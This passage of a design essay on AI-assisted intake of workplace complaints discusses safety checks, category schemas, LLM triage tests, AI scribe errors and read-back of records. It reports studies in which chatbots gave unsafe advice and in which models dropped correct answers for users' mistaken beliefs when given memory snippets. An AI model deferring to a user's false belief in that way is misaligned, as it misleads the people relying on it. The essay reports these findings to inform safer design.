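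The clinicians in the Sona trial followed up a missed call with emails and up to three more calls over three days, and later with text messages too. This is conscientious care for most people, but it could expose someone whose partner checks their phone. The system should ask, "What is a safe way to contact you, and when?" and whether the caseworker may leave a message. Until the person has answered, nobody should send anything that mentions the report. If someone's life is in danger, the caseworker may have to break this rule, and should warn the police that the abuser may be present.

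Advice can also put the person in danger, as Prakash and colleagues found when they tested chatbots on spyware and tracking. In *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) later found damaging guidance in 19.6 per cent of the chatbot answers they checked by hand. Every chatbot gave some advice that ignored the risk of making the abuser more dangerous. An intake system that learns about a tracking app should therefore not tell the person to delete it. Instead, the system can ask whether they have another device they trust, and pass the question to a specialist.

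### One check for the employee

The assistant needs to check only one thing in the employee's message, the tight chest. The lost sleep alone doesn't suggest suicide, and the employee doesn't mention a threat or a child.

The check is easy to skip because the car suggests anxiety. *Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description* examines calls to a Danish medical hotline about 19 patients whose cases staff may have treated as less urgent than they were. One man phoned about his wife's abdominal pain, and the hospital found that she had had a heart attack, which the hotline had missed. The researchers rated the quality of most of the calls as acceptable, so people can handle a conversation competently and still miss an emergency that doesn't sound like one.

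The system can ask:

> Thank you for writing this. We will come back to your shifts and your supervisor. First, we need to check that you are safe. You said your chest goes tight when you see his car. Does it feel tight now?

In its first sentences, the system promises to return to the complaint, so that the employee doesn't think it has filed the complaint under health. It keeps the word "tight" in its question because someone who feels pressure but no pain could truthfully answer no to "Are you experiencing chest pain?"

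If the employee says yes or isn't sure, the system should immediately show the emergency number and a short message approved by clinicians, and alert the caseworker on duty. It shouldn't first ask how long the tightness has lasted or whether the supervisor is nearby. It can add, "We have saved what you wrote, and you can finish it another day."

If the answer is no, the system should tell the employee how to reach a health service and what to do if the tightness comes back. It should then return to the account: "You said your supervisor has kept changing your shifts since you said no to driving home with him. You can tell me more about that, or start wherever you like." The report should keep the question about the chest and its answer together, and leave the complaint type blank for now.

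## Assigning categories after the account is given

After the free account and the safety check, the employee's record still has no complaint type. Someone has to choose one before the institution can send the report to the right people or compare it with other reports. The system could show the employee a list or leave the choice to software or a caseworker. Survey researchers have found that a list changes the answers people give, and tests of medical triage suggest that software also has trouble with lists.

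### How a list changes the answer

The survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people what they would most prefer in a job. Some answered in their own words, and others chose from a card that listed five things. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reports that nearly 60 per cent of the first group's answers fell outside the five categories, while only 1 per cent of the people who saw the card gave an answer that wasn't on it.

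| What people preferred | Chose it from the card | Gave it in their own words |
|---|---|---|
| A feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| Satisfaction, or liking the job | Not on the card | 17.0% |
| Pleasant or enjoyable work | Not on the card | 15.4% |
| Work conditions | Not on the card | 14.9% |

Some of the gap may come from the coding, because the researchers matched "accomplishment" on the card with open answers about "stimulating work", which isn't quite the same. A badly chosen list could also explain the gap, so Schuman and Presser wrote a new one from the open answers and repeated the experiment. The new list still covered only 58 per cent of what people said unprompted.

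Letting people add their own answer doesn't solve the problem. After the 2008 US presidential election, pollsters asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. According to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, 58 per cent chose the economy when it was one of five options, and 35 per cent named it when there was no list. People who heard the five options could name something else, but only 8 per cent did, compared with 43 per cent of those who heard no list. People will probably leave an "Other" box on a complaint form unused in the same way.

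Lists have some advantages. Kalton and Schuman mention indirect evidence that answers chosen from a well-made list sometimes classify people more accurately than answers in their own words. A list can remind people of things they would have left out, which is also why questions about specific acts uncover assaults that broader questions miss. And these experiments concerned opinions, so nobody could check which answers were right.

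But facts depend on definitions too. In a check on the 1966 census of England and Wales, one householder in six had given the wrong number of rooms. The researchers thought people already knew how many rooms they had by their own definition and ignored the official one. An employee deciding whether to tick "harassment" will likewise use their own idea of it, whatever the policy says.

People also choose an answer when they have no opinion. Schuman and Presser asked about two proposed laws so obscure that hardly anyone could have heard of them, and 30 per cent of people gave an opinion. When the question offered "no opinion" as a choice, that fell to 10 per cent or less. A complaint form with no "not sure" option will therefore record some categories that people chose without believing they fit, and nobody will be able to tell which ones afterwards.

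### What happens to cases under "Other"

A caseworker or a program can choose the category instead of the employee, but the list of categories can still be wrong. In *Sorting Things Out*, a study of classification systems, Bowker and Star (1999) argue that every category favours one point of view and silences another. They consider this unavoidable and therefore an ethical choice. The label "scheduling dispute", for example, reflects the point of view of whoever manages the rota.

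Anything that fits none of the labels goes into a residual category, such as "other", "miscellaneous" or "none of the above". Bowker and Star counted seven such folders on one of their own computers. According to the reading notes *sorting things out*, their book also uses the term "garbage categories" for places where people put things they don't know what to do with.

Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, points out that things become residual for many different reasons, which makes a single "Other" box hard to manage. It might contain a report about two problems at once, a report from someone who didn't want to give details, and a kind of complaint the institution has never seen before. The caseworker needs to split the first report in two, leave the second person alone, and tell someone about the new kind of complaint. A monthly count of "Other" can't show which of these responses is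 needed.

People may also force an unfamiliar answer into a distinction they already use. Star grew up in Rhode Island, where children greeted a newcomer by asking "What are you?" and expected some mixture of Italian, Portuguese and the like. When she told them she was half Jewish, a quarter Scottish and a quarter English, some asked if that meant she wasn't Catholic. A caseworker who reads the supervisor message and asks only "So is it harassment or not?" does much the same.

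### Why four vignettes decide the emergency rate

Recent tests of medical triage show how software performs when it has to choose one category. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They ran each of the 60 resulting case descriptions in 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, and whether something like insurance made it hard to get care.

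ChatGPT Health had to answer each of the 960 prompts with one of four letters. A meant monitoring the problem at home, B seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D going to the emergency department now. The researchers told it to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52 per cent), it chose C instead of D. It also told 65 per cent of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor.

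The 64 emergency responses come from only four vignettes, each in 16 variants. For half of the 60 vignettes, the doctors who set the correct answers accepted two neighbouring levels, often C or D, and the researchers left these out of the emergency rate. Of the 30 vignettes with a single correct level, four were emergencies: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes), each with and without test results. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors.

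One of the journal's reviewers told Ramaswamy and colleagues that the variants mostly made little difference to the answers, so the 960 tests weren't really separate. The team had by then added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and a severe allergic reaction, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 tests of these right. The 52 per cent is therefore a worrying result about two conditions that can get worse quickly, not an estimate of how often the service misses emergencies in general.

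In borderline cases, remarks from family or friends that played down the symptoms roughly quadrupled the share of answers that moved to a different level, from 3.3 to 13.3 per cent, but 30 of the 32 answers that moved after such remarks stayed within the range the doctors had accepted. Of the 40 answers that moved, including eight without any remark, just over half (21) moved towards less urgent care. According to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, under-triage in clear cases that needed urgent or emergency care was slightly less common with the remarks than without them (13.4 against 17.9 per cent), though that difference could easily be due to chance.

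This still matters for intake, where borderline cases are common and people often play down their own problems. A remark like "It's not really harassment, I suppose" could make a program more likely to choose a less serious label, even if the rest of the message supported a more serious one.

Details irrelevant to the category can also affect the response. When a man wrote that he had thought about taking a lot of pills, ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis message in all 16 variants. When the researchers added normal blood test results to the same case, it displayed none.

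### Letters, prose and the step between them

A reviewer had also asked Ramaswamy and colleagues to let the model answer freely and then sort its answers into the four levels. A different team did this in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. In their first study, they wrote an asthma case and gave it to five models 25 times in each format. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care four times, Gemini 3 Flash six times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. In free text, all three recommended it every time. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

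That evidence makes it seem that the forced letter caused the problem. But the team then gave six models the standard variant of all 60 original vignettes, in four formats. For two of the formats, a language model had rewritten the vignettes the way a patient might write, without changing the facts, and a doctor had checked the rewrites.

| Wording | Answer | Correct level, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
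|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Like a patient's | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Like a patient's | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Natural wording with a forced letter did best in the second study, although the first study alone might suggest that categories distort. Free text produced more under-triage on the emergency vignettes, so it is not safer. Even asthma gave the opposite result. The models chose emergency care in four of 12 runs on the original symptoms-only vignette with the original letter format, and in none of 12 runs on the patient-like version with free text. The effect of the format depends on the case and the model.

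Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise*, found the same inconsistency in smaller models that anyone can download. Free text raised the score of one version of Google's Gemma by about 17 percentage points and lowered that of a larger version by 10. The researchers also found that, as the models processed a case, their internal activity represented its medical content and urgency about equally well in both formats. The clearest differences between formats appeared just before the answer. There may be earlier differences that the researchers didn't measure, but developers have reason to test how a model chooses a label separately from how it processes the account.

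Part of the error in the free-text results comes from converting written answers into lettered levels of urgency. Two of the six models tested on all 60 vignettes, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also acted as judges and each assigned a level to every free-text answer, including its own. They disagreed on 11.5 per cent of the answers to the patient-like versions. On the emergency vignettes, whenever the level they assigned to a free-text answer was too low, it was C, "within 24 to 48 hours". A typical answer advised the patient with diabetes to check their blood sugar and ketones, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The scale has a level for "now" but none for "today". The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they chose C.

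A single-letter answer also can't express a condition. By the team's rough count, 60 per cent of the free-text answers made more urgent care depend on information the model didn't have, and 37 per cent asked the patient at least one question. In a real conversation the patient could reply, and the advice would change.

A doctor then checked 24 of the answers, many of them chosen because they were hard to score, without seeing the judges' labels. The two judges had agreed on only 13. The doctor labelled 23 of the answers, matching at least one judge on 14 and both on four. The team then asked the doctor what 15 of the disputed answers literally recommended and, separately, what the patient ought to do. The doctor agreed with at least one judge every time on the first question, but gave a response within the range Ramaswamy's team had accepted on only six for the second. Much of the apparent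 error was therefore a disagreement about medicine. The doctor considered 20 of the 23 answers safe, but one doctor's view of a small and deliberately difficult sample can't establish how safe the models are.

The models also gave a new answer in each format, so nobody can say exactly how much of the difference came from the advice and how much from the scoring. The problem persists in newer models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on questions about breathing problems and found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8 per cent of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16 per cent and Grok 4.1 22 per cent.

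An intake system can avoid some of these errors. It should choose categories from the person's own account, not from a model's advice or summary, because each rewriting can introduce mistakes. Its urgency levels should match what staff can do. For example, if a caseworker can read a report the same day, there should be a level called "today". If the right level depends on a missing fact, the system should ask for it before choosing.

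### When the right answer is none of them

Ramaswamy and colleagues didn't let ChatGPT Health answer that no level fitted or that it needed more information, and later tests that required a letter didn't allow those answers either. Fraile Navarro and colleagues added a fifth label, "deferred", but only for scoring free-text answers after the models had written them. In one such answer, the larger Gemma model gave three different recommendations, depending on the patient's blood pressure. An exam grader would count that as a failure to choose, but at intake it would be more useful than a letter because it shows that the next question should be about blood pressure.

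When models can answer more freely, they sometimes make no explicit recommendation. This happened in between 1.3 and 4 per cent of answers in the test on breathing problems. But every case in that test had an agreed correct level, so we can't tell from these figures whether the models would withhold a recommendation when they should.

A developer can test whether a classifier forces accounts into categories by using three sets of test accounts. One set should fit the schema, another should lack the fact that decides between two labels, and a third should describe something the schema doesn't cover. The developer can easily make more of the third kind by taking accounts with a clear label and deleting that label from the list. A good classifier will then answer "does not fit" instead of picking the nearest remaining label. The developer also has to count needless refusals to assign a label,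 because a classifier that always answered "does not fit" would never force a fit but would be useless.

### What to store in each field

The system should finish the conversation and save the account before any category is assigned. A separate program can then read the account and fill in the fields. Ideally, the conversational model is not given the list of complaint types, so it can't steer the conversation towards them. Only the safety check has to run during the conversation, because it can't wait. Separating the steps also lets a developer rerun the classification with a better model without troubling the person again.

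The program should consider each label separately instead of picking the best one. In a randomised test of 4,581 American adults by Pew Research Center (2019), half ticked every item that applied on a list of unpleasant experiences, such as losing a home to foreclosure, and half answered yes or no to each. Pew concluded that separate questions tend to give more accurate answers, especially on sensitive subjects, and now generally avoids tick-all lists. Software may behave differently from people, but separate decisions at least allow an account to have several labels and stop the program from dropping a health problem once it has found a dispute over shifts.

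Two values need to be available throughout. "Does not fit" means that the person reported something the schema has no label for. It can apply to part of an account, alongside other labels. "Not stated" means that the person gave no information for a field in the schema.

With each value, the record should store the exact words that support it, and one of these statuses:

- Stated: the person gave this information.
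- Inferred: a program or a caseworker worked it out, and the record shows which.
- Did not know: the system asked, and the person had no answer.
- Declined: the person skipped the question or refused to answer it.
- Never asked: nobody raised the subject.

The last three all leave the field empty, but the caseworker should handle them differently. A caseworker can freely ask about something that has not come up. If the person declined to answer, the caseworker should consider whether to ask at all, and nobody should treat the refusal as a "no". Storing the person's exact words lets a reader judge a label in seconds. It also discourages invention, because ordinary code can check that the words appear in the conversation, though not that they justify the label.

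Urgency needs its own field because the seriousness of a complaint doesn't always determine how soon it needs attention. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* reports a test in which models were told to consider how serious a condition might be separately from how soon someone should see the patient. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 88.3 per cent, their best results in the study. The researchers ran this test only once and call it preliminary.

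### The fields for the supervisor message

Suppose the employee sent the original message, answered "No, not now" to the question about the tight chest, skipped the question about unwanted touching, and then stopped replying. The schema still has the labels "harassment", "scheduling dispute" and "health concern".

| Field | Value | Exact words | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling dispute | Yes | "My supervisor keeps changing my shifts" | Stated |
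| Health concern | Yes: lost sleep, tight chest | "I haven't been sleeping, and my chest goes tight when I see his car" | Stated |
| Harassment | Possible, for a caseworker to decide | "since I said no to driving home with him" | Inferred by the program |
| Employee's own view of the label | Doubts that it is harassment | "It's not really harassment, I suppose" | Stated |
| Does not fit | Shift changes that followed a refusal | "keeps changing my shifts since I said no" | Stated |
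| Start | March or earlier; unclear what started | "I think it started in March, maybe before" | Stated |
| Chest tight now | No | "No, not now" | Stated |
| Unwanted touching | Not stated | None | Declined |
| Cause of the tight chest | Not stated | None | Never asked |
| Outcome wanted | Not stated | None | Never asked |
| Must not see the report | The supervisor | "My supervisor keeps changing my shifts" | Inferred by the program |
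| Urgency | A caseworker reads it today | "my chest goes tight when I see his car" | Inferred by the program |

The record includes both the program's label of "possible" harassment and the employee's doubt that it was harassment. The label is enough to get the report to someone who knows the harassment policy, without accusing anyone. Because the employee's doubt is recorded beside it, a caseworker can't honestly write that the employee complained of harassment or ruled it out.

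The "does not fit" row records the connection that tick boxes alone left out. It uses "followed" because the employee's "since" could mean "after" or "because". A program that wrote "shift changes in retaliation for a refusal" would have prejudged the question the caseworker has to investigate.

A caseworker with 30 reports to read may skip most of the twelve rows for one short message. The screen can show the labels, the urgency and the supporting words first, and collapse the fields that nobody asked about. Some schemas could also drop a few rows, but they must keep the one that withholds the report from the supervisor. Ordinary code should enforce that restriction, because a caseworker may notice it too late.

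### Who deals with the cases that do not fit

A "does not fit" label only helps if someone acts on it. Each report with this label needs a named person who reads it within a fixed time and decides where it goes. Otherwise the label becomes another "Other" category, and a classifier that applies it correctly will send the most unusual complaints where they wait longest. The British 101 line sensibly sends doubtful calls straight to the police instead of queuing them for later sorting.

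The owner also needs the power to get the schema changed. Every month or so, a small group could read together the supporting words from all the cases that fit no label. If several employees have described worse treatment after saying no to something, the schema needs a label for it. Since the system has kept the original accounts, the program can also apply the new label to older reports, and the employer can see whether the same supervisor appears in them. The program should keep the old labels, with their dates, so that any change in last year's figures can be explained.

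Even careful designers miss categories that matter to people. Salganik's *Wiki surveys* describes a project in which the New York City mayor's office asked residents to choose between ideas for a greener city. It started with 25 ideas from earlier consultations and let people add their own. The 1,436 participants added 464, including eight of the ten that scored highest. Ranking policies is very different from reporting abuse, but the method of starting with a reasonable list and using what people write to improve it would also suit a schema.

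An institution can leave only so many reports unsorted. If 40 per cent of 5,000 reports a year didn't fit, someone would have to read and route 2,000 by hand, and patterns among them would be hard to see. A high share may mean that the schema is poor or that the program is too cautious. To find out which, two caseworkers can label a sample of the unsorted reports without seeing each other's answers. If they agree on an existing label, the program needs adjusting, but if neither can find a label that fits, the schema needs to change.

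Changing a schema also has drawbacks. Bowker and Star describe the US government's decision in 1997 to let people choose more than one race in official statistics. People who identified as multiracial had marched on Washington over the issue, while many African-American and Hispanic civil rights groups feared that the change would blur distinctions that policy depended on. An employer that allows several labels per report faces a smaller version of this problem. If one report counts as both a scheduling dispute and a health concern, the totals add up to more than the number of reports, and a manager can make harassment look rarer by counting only the reports labeled harassment and nothing else. The employer should publish both the number of reports with each label and the overall number.

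If every report had its own label, the employer couldn't use the labels to compare reports, so the review should merge labels as well as add them. If reports of "bullying" and "intimidation" go to the same caseworkers, under the same policy and with the same deadline, the employer probably needs only one label for both. The person's own word will still be in the next column.

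## Writing the record and having the person correct it

Labels help an institution send a report to the right place, but the caseworker who opens it will usually read a written summary first, and on a busy day may read nothing else. Police forces have long relied on such summaries. A witness talks, an officer writes the account as if the witness had dictated it, and the witness signs it.

### How police officers rewrite what witnesses say

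Milne and colleagues examined 15 British cases, mostly thefts, and found that every statement differed from the interview. The most accurate statement recorded 87 per cent of the details unchanged. The least accurate recorded only 16 of 83 unchanged, and the officer had left out more than half of the details. Thirteen statements contained something the witness had never said. The table shows some of the changes.

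| What the witness said | What the officer wrote |
|---|---|
| "Few of the lads" | "Gang of youths" |
| "One of them" was carrying a television | "They were carrying TV" |
| "Couldn't hear what was being said" | "I recall the conversation during this" |
| "I didn't actually see any damage" | Nothing |
| Nothing | "There were no obstructions to my view" |

Most of these changes make the witness more useful to a prosecutor. Milne and colleagues suggest that some officers write what they think a good statement should contain. They also point out that it is hard to listen, plan the next question and take notes at the same time. Many of the errors may therefore be unintentional.

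Officers also rearrange the story. Linguists have studied this since at least 1991, when Jonsson and Linell's *Story generations* compared interrogations about fraud, theft and shoplifting with the written reports. Van Charldorp's *What happened?* (2014) examined 11 interrogations of suspects and found that the written story was more factual and precise than the spoken one, and made the suspect's actions look more intentional. The police imposed their own structure and chronology, starting during the interview.

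A British statement doesn't have to include the officer's questions either, so a reader can't tell whether the witness volunteered a detail or only agreed to it.

### What AI note-takers get wrong

An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Because it can listen and write at the same time, it might leave out less than a person does. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* gives some support for this. In 18 pairs of notes on the same appointments, the AI notes scored 4.56 out of 5 for thoroughness and the clinicians' notes scored 3.94. The AI notes scored slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83), but that difference means little with so few pairs.

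Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors check 450 notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of 25 consultations. The transcripts did not support 1.47 per cent of the sentences in the notes, and the notes left out clinically relevant information from 3.45 per cent of the sentences in the transcripts. That is about one invented sentence for every two or three notes and almost four omissions per note. Forty-four per cent of the inventions could have affected diagnosis or treatment, compared with 17 per cent of the omissions. GPT-4 is now old, and several of the researchers work for a company that makes an AI scribe.

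Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, got a much worse result. They played recordings of 14 simulated appointments to five digital scribes and found that 26.3 per cent of the key details were missing or wrong in the notes. A free product did worst, at 46 per cent. The four commercial products ranged from 17 to 23 per cent. About three-quarters of the errors were omissions.

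Much of the gap between the two studies comes from what they counted. A transcript contains greetings and repetition that no note needs, and counting them makes the omission rate look smaller. Anderson and colleagues measured omissions against a checklist of details that mattered. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed checklist for reporting such studies, published rates of invented content in medical summaries range from 1.47 to 61.6 per cent. Anyone buying an intake system should ask what the supplier's error rate is a percentage of.

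Newer scribes still make these mistakes. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, describes a comparison of two scribes with ordinary note-taking, in which both scribes produced clinically significant inaccuracies. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that the patient body Healthwatch England found scribes making these two kinds of error.

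Social work is closer to the reports of abuse that an intake system receives. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, held 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who use AI transcription tools. Its researcher Oliver Bruff presented the results in CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* One tool had recorded signs of suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned. Other records focused on the weather or someone's pets when the social worker needed them to cover the parents' arguments, which were distressing the child.

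A serious error can look harmless. Maitra, Sleep and colleagues (2025) report in *AI is being used in social services* that a child protection worker in Australia used ChatGPT to draft documents, and that it called a doll used for sexual purposes an "age-appropriate toy". A tired reader could easily miss the error.

None of this proves that people would write better records. Most of the social workers were enthusiastic about the tools, and Parker (2026) accepts in *Scribe and prejudice?* that the records may be as good as an overstretched social worker's own notes, or better.

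### What goes missing when software keeps snippets

Some AI products extract short facts from each conversation, store them, and give the model those facts, rather than the conversation itself, the next time the person writes. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested what this does to a model's judgement in *Recalling Too Well*. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked the model a question it would get wrong if it relied on that belief.

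GPT-5.2 abandoned a right answer for the user's wrong one on 6.1 per cent of moral questions when it had the whole conversation, and on 41 per cent when it had only the snippets stored by a product called Mem0. On science questions the rate rose only from 4.9 to 7.8 per cent. The snippets tended to preserve what the user believed and lose whatever had corrected it. When GPT-5.2 instead had a prose summary of both sides of the conversation, compressed about as much as the snippets, the rate on moral questions fell to 12.8 per cent.

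The conversations were synthetic, and the researchers measured wrong answers rather than unfaithful records, but the same thing could happen at intake. If someone says "It's not really harassment, I suppose", a memory system might store "User says it is not harassment". A model reading that a week later would have no indication that it might be wrong.

Asgari and colleagues found a similar problem within a single note. Across 25 notes, serious inventions rose from 4 to 25 and serious omissions from 24 to 47 when GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from that list. When GPT-4 filled in a structured format straight from the transcript, it made 61 serious omissions at first, but none after the researchers had improved the instructions several times.

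An intake system should therefore write its summary from the transcript, not from the fields it has already filled in. If the person comes back later, the model should reread the transcript too.

### A record in three layers

*For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, distinguishes transcription, which should be faithful to speech, from writing the clinical record, which requires judgement. A record should keep what the person said separate from any judgement about what matters in it, so that readers can tell which is which.

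The bottom layer is the full transcript. It includes every question the system asked, every page it showed, and the time of each message, because a caseworker may need to know what prompted an answer. A voice system should also keep the recording, if the person has agreed, because transcripts can contain errors. Four of the scribes that Anderson and colleagues tested produced transcripts. These had an average of 14 errors per appointment that could have affected the note, and about a fifth of those errors reached it.

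The middle layer is a summary in the person's words, in which every line links to the part of the transcript it came from. The system can quote a short account instead of summarising it. It must select from a long one, and the selection can distort the account even if every quotation is exact. Ordinary code can help by highlighting each sentence of the transcript that no line of the summary links to.

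The top layer is the institution's interpretation. It records the labels, the urgency and any suspected connection between events, and which program or person made each judgment. The caseworker's screen should always keep this layer separate from the summary. If "possible harassment" appears among the employee's own sentences, a reader will assume that the employee said it.

Caseworkers may complain that three layers mean more reading, but they only need to open the transcript when a line in the summary looks odd or a decision depends on it. They do need to be able to reach the transcript with one click.

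### Rules for the summary

The summary should keep every hedge with the detail it qualifies and add no new ones. In one of Anderson and colleagues' simulated cases, a doctor decided to admit a patient with sepsis immediately and start an antibiotic, but the free scribe wrote that admission would be considered. The researchers judged this the only error that could have killed someone. Verbs such as "claims" and "alleges" similarly add doubt to a complaint that "writes" and "says" do not.

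If the person contradicts themselves, the summary should give both statements in the order they came and leave the caseworker to ask about the difference. If the person explicitly changes their mind, the summary should put the latest version first and say that it replaces an earlier one. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test consultation in which a clinician suggested a thumb splint, then settled on a wrist brace, but the scribe recorded the splint as applied.

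The record should keep events in the order the person told them. A caseworker may well need a timeline, but it belongs in the interpretation, because putting events in chronological order often means guessing. In the supervisor message, for instance, it isn't clear what started in March.

A summary should record a denial only if the person heard the question and answered it. In a study of simulated appointments with an interpreter, *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026), a doctor asked about black stools or bright red blood. The interpreter deliberately left out the black stools, and the patient answered no. Both AI scribes wrote that the patient had denied having either.

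Pauses in spoken accounts also need careful recording. *Understanding the role of transcription in evidential consistency of police interview records* shows that official transcripts of British police interviews leave out much of the interaction, which later readers can't recover. Haworth and colleagues (2023) want transcribers to mark pauses consistently, though they accept that no transcript can be perfect. A record can say that the person "paused for eight seconds" without interpreting the pause by writing "hesitated".

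The record of a translated account should keep the original words beside the translation and identify the person or program that translated them. Rabotin and colleagues scripted 20 interpreter errors into their appointments. One scribe repeated 11 of them in its notes and the other repeated 12. When a patient said "three months ago" in Spanish and the interpreter said "more than three months ago", both scribes recorded the longer period. One scribe sometimes recovered the patient's meaning from the Spanish, so software may be able to catch some of these errors, but only if it has the original words.

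### Showing the person the record

Read-back means showing people the record so that they can correct it. Unlike any caseworker, they know what happened and what they meant. But people are not very good at finding mistakes in a text they expect to be right. Milne and colleagues cite an experiment by Sagana and others in which witnesses failed to notice changes that the researchers had secretly made to their statements.

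Professionals miss errors as well. Anderson and colleagues cite research that found errors in between 4.8 and 71 per cent of dictated notes that clinicians had already signed. Some of the social workers Bruff described spent two minutes skimming a record for glaring errors, while others checked it line by line and saved no time. None thought errors were getting into their own records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' records.

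Omissions are especially hard to spot, because the reader has to remember what ought to be there. Someone who lived through the events may read "Shifts changed" and supply the rest without noticing it is missing. The system should therefore show the original messages beside the summary and highlight any sentence the summary leaves out.

People may also adopt the summary's wording. Milne and colleagues warn that a witness who rereads a faulty statement before a trial may come to remember the events as the statement describes them. In one experiment, misleading AI summaries made eyewitnesses much less accurate. To reduce this risk, the system should use the person's own words and show the summary only once, after the person has finished their account and before they send the report.

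"Is this correct?" is a poor way to ask for corrections, because the easiest answer is yes. An intake system could write:

> Your messages are on the left and our summary is on the right. The summary may be wrong or leave something out. What, if anything, would you change? You can answer now, come back later, or send the report without reading the summary. If you don't read it, we will tell the caseworker that you haven't checked it.

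This wording makes it clear that the summary may be wrong, which should make it easier for someone to disagree with an institution. It also makes reading optional. A person who has just described an assault may be unable to face reading the account, and pressing Send shouldn't count as agreement with a summary they haven't read. If the account is long, the system can offer just the few lines that affect how urgent the report is or who receives it, and leave the rest for another day.

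The person should also be able to see the institution's interpretation, but only after they have reviewed the summary. The system shouldn't ask them to approve the interpretation. They can add a comment, such as "I don't want to call it that", and the caseworker will see it beside the label.

People also care whether a member of staff checks the record. In the same webinar, the legal scholar Jed Meers described an experiment in which carers read about a social care assessment. They rated it much lower on almost every measure when the social worker used an AI note-taker and the description didn't mention anyone checking the summary. The institution should tell people who will check their record, though promising a check doesn't ensure that it's done well.

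### When a correction changes the account

A person may object to something in the summary that they never said. If the summary contains "anxiety" and the employee writes, "I only said my chest goes tight," the system made the mistake. It should fix the summary and log the error as its own, and nobody should treat the correction as a change in the employee's story.

Sometimes the summary correctly records what the person said, but the person now wants to change it. Suppose the employee comes back the next day, reads the summary and says, "It was the shifts that started then. I found the old rota, and it was February." The summary should show the new date first and the old one below it, with the time each was given and a note that the employee had read the summary in between. If the system replaced March with February everywhere, a caseworker who later opened the transcript might think somebody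 had tampered with the record.

If the record keeps both versions, someone defending the supervisor could point to the difference. But an open correction, with the reason beside it, looks much better than a discrepancy the other side discovers. The original hedge, "maybe before", also shows that the employee was never sure of March.

The draft belongs to the person until they press Send, and they should be able to delete a passage altogether, as users of Spot could. The exception is anything the system has already passed on because of immediate danger. After sending, they can add to the account but not silently remove anything from it.

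An accurate record matters to the person as well as to the institution. *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies*, an article from the British Association of Social Workers, quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute's point that records can help people understand significant events in their lives and seek redress when things go wrong. Someone who reads their file years later should be able to recognise what they said.

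### Two records of the supervisor message

Here is a bad record of the employee's message:

> Sexual harassment by supervisor since March. Shifts changed. Poor sleep. Anxiety.

A caseworker can read this record in five seconds, and it might turn out to be true, but the employee had doubted the word "harassment" and never used the word "sexual". The record also drops the employee's hedges about the date and presents it as the date of the harassment. It changes a tight chest to anxiety and omits the refused drive home and the car.

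A faithful summary, including the next day's correction, could look like this.

| Summary | Source in the transcript |
|---|---|
| "My supervisor keeps changing my shifts since I said no to driving home with him." | First message |
| "It's not really harassment, I suppose." | First message |
| "I haven't been sleeping, and my chest goes tight when I see his car." | First message |
| The shift changes began in February, according to the old rota the employee found. This replaces "I think it started in March, maybe before." | Correction made the next day, after reading the summary; first message |
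| The system asked whether the employee's chest felt tight at that moment. The employee answered, "No, not now." | Safety check |
| The system asked its standard question about unwanted touching. The employee skipped it. | Question after the account |

The interpretation appears separately:

> The program suggested these categories, which have not yet been reviewed: scheduling dispute, health concern and possible harassment. The cause of the tight chest is unknown. A caseworker should read this report today. The supervisor must not see it.

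This version takes perhaps 40 seconds to read, so a caseworker with 30 similar reports would need about 20 minutes to read them all. That is a lot of time, but with the bad record, the caseworker would have to phone the employee just to find out what had happened.

Read-back might not have fixed the bad record. If the system had shown the employee only those four fragments and asked "Is this correct?", the employee could easily have said yes, since the supervisor, the shifts and the bad nights were all there. The file would then have contained an accusation the employee never made, with a note that the employee had confirmed it.

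## Checking the record against what the person said

People may miss errors when they read their own records, and a caseworker sees only a few records at a time. An institution that wants to know how often its system gets accounts wrong therefore has to score a sample of records. The usual method is to break each account and its record into small pieces and count how many match.

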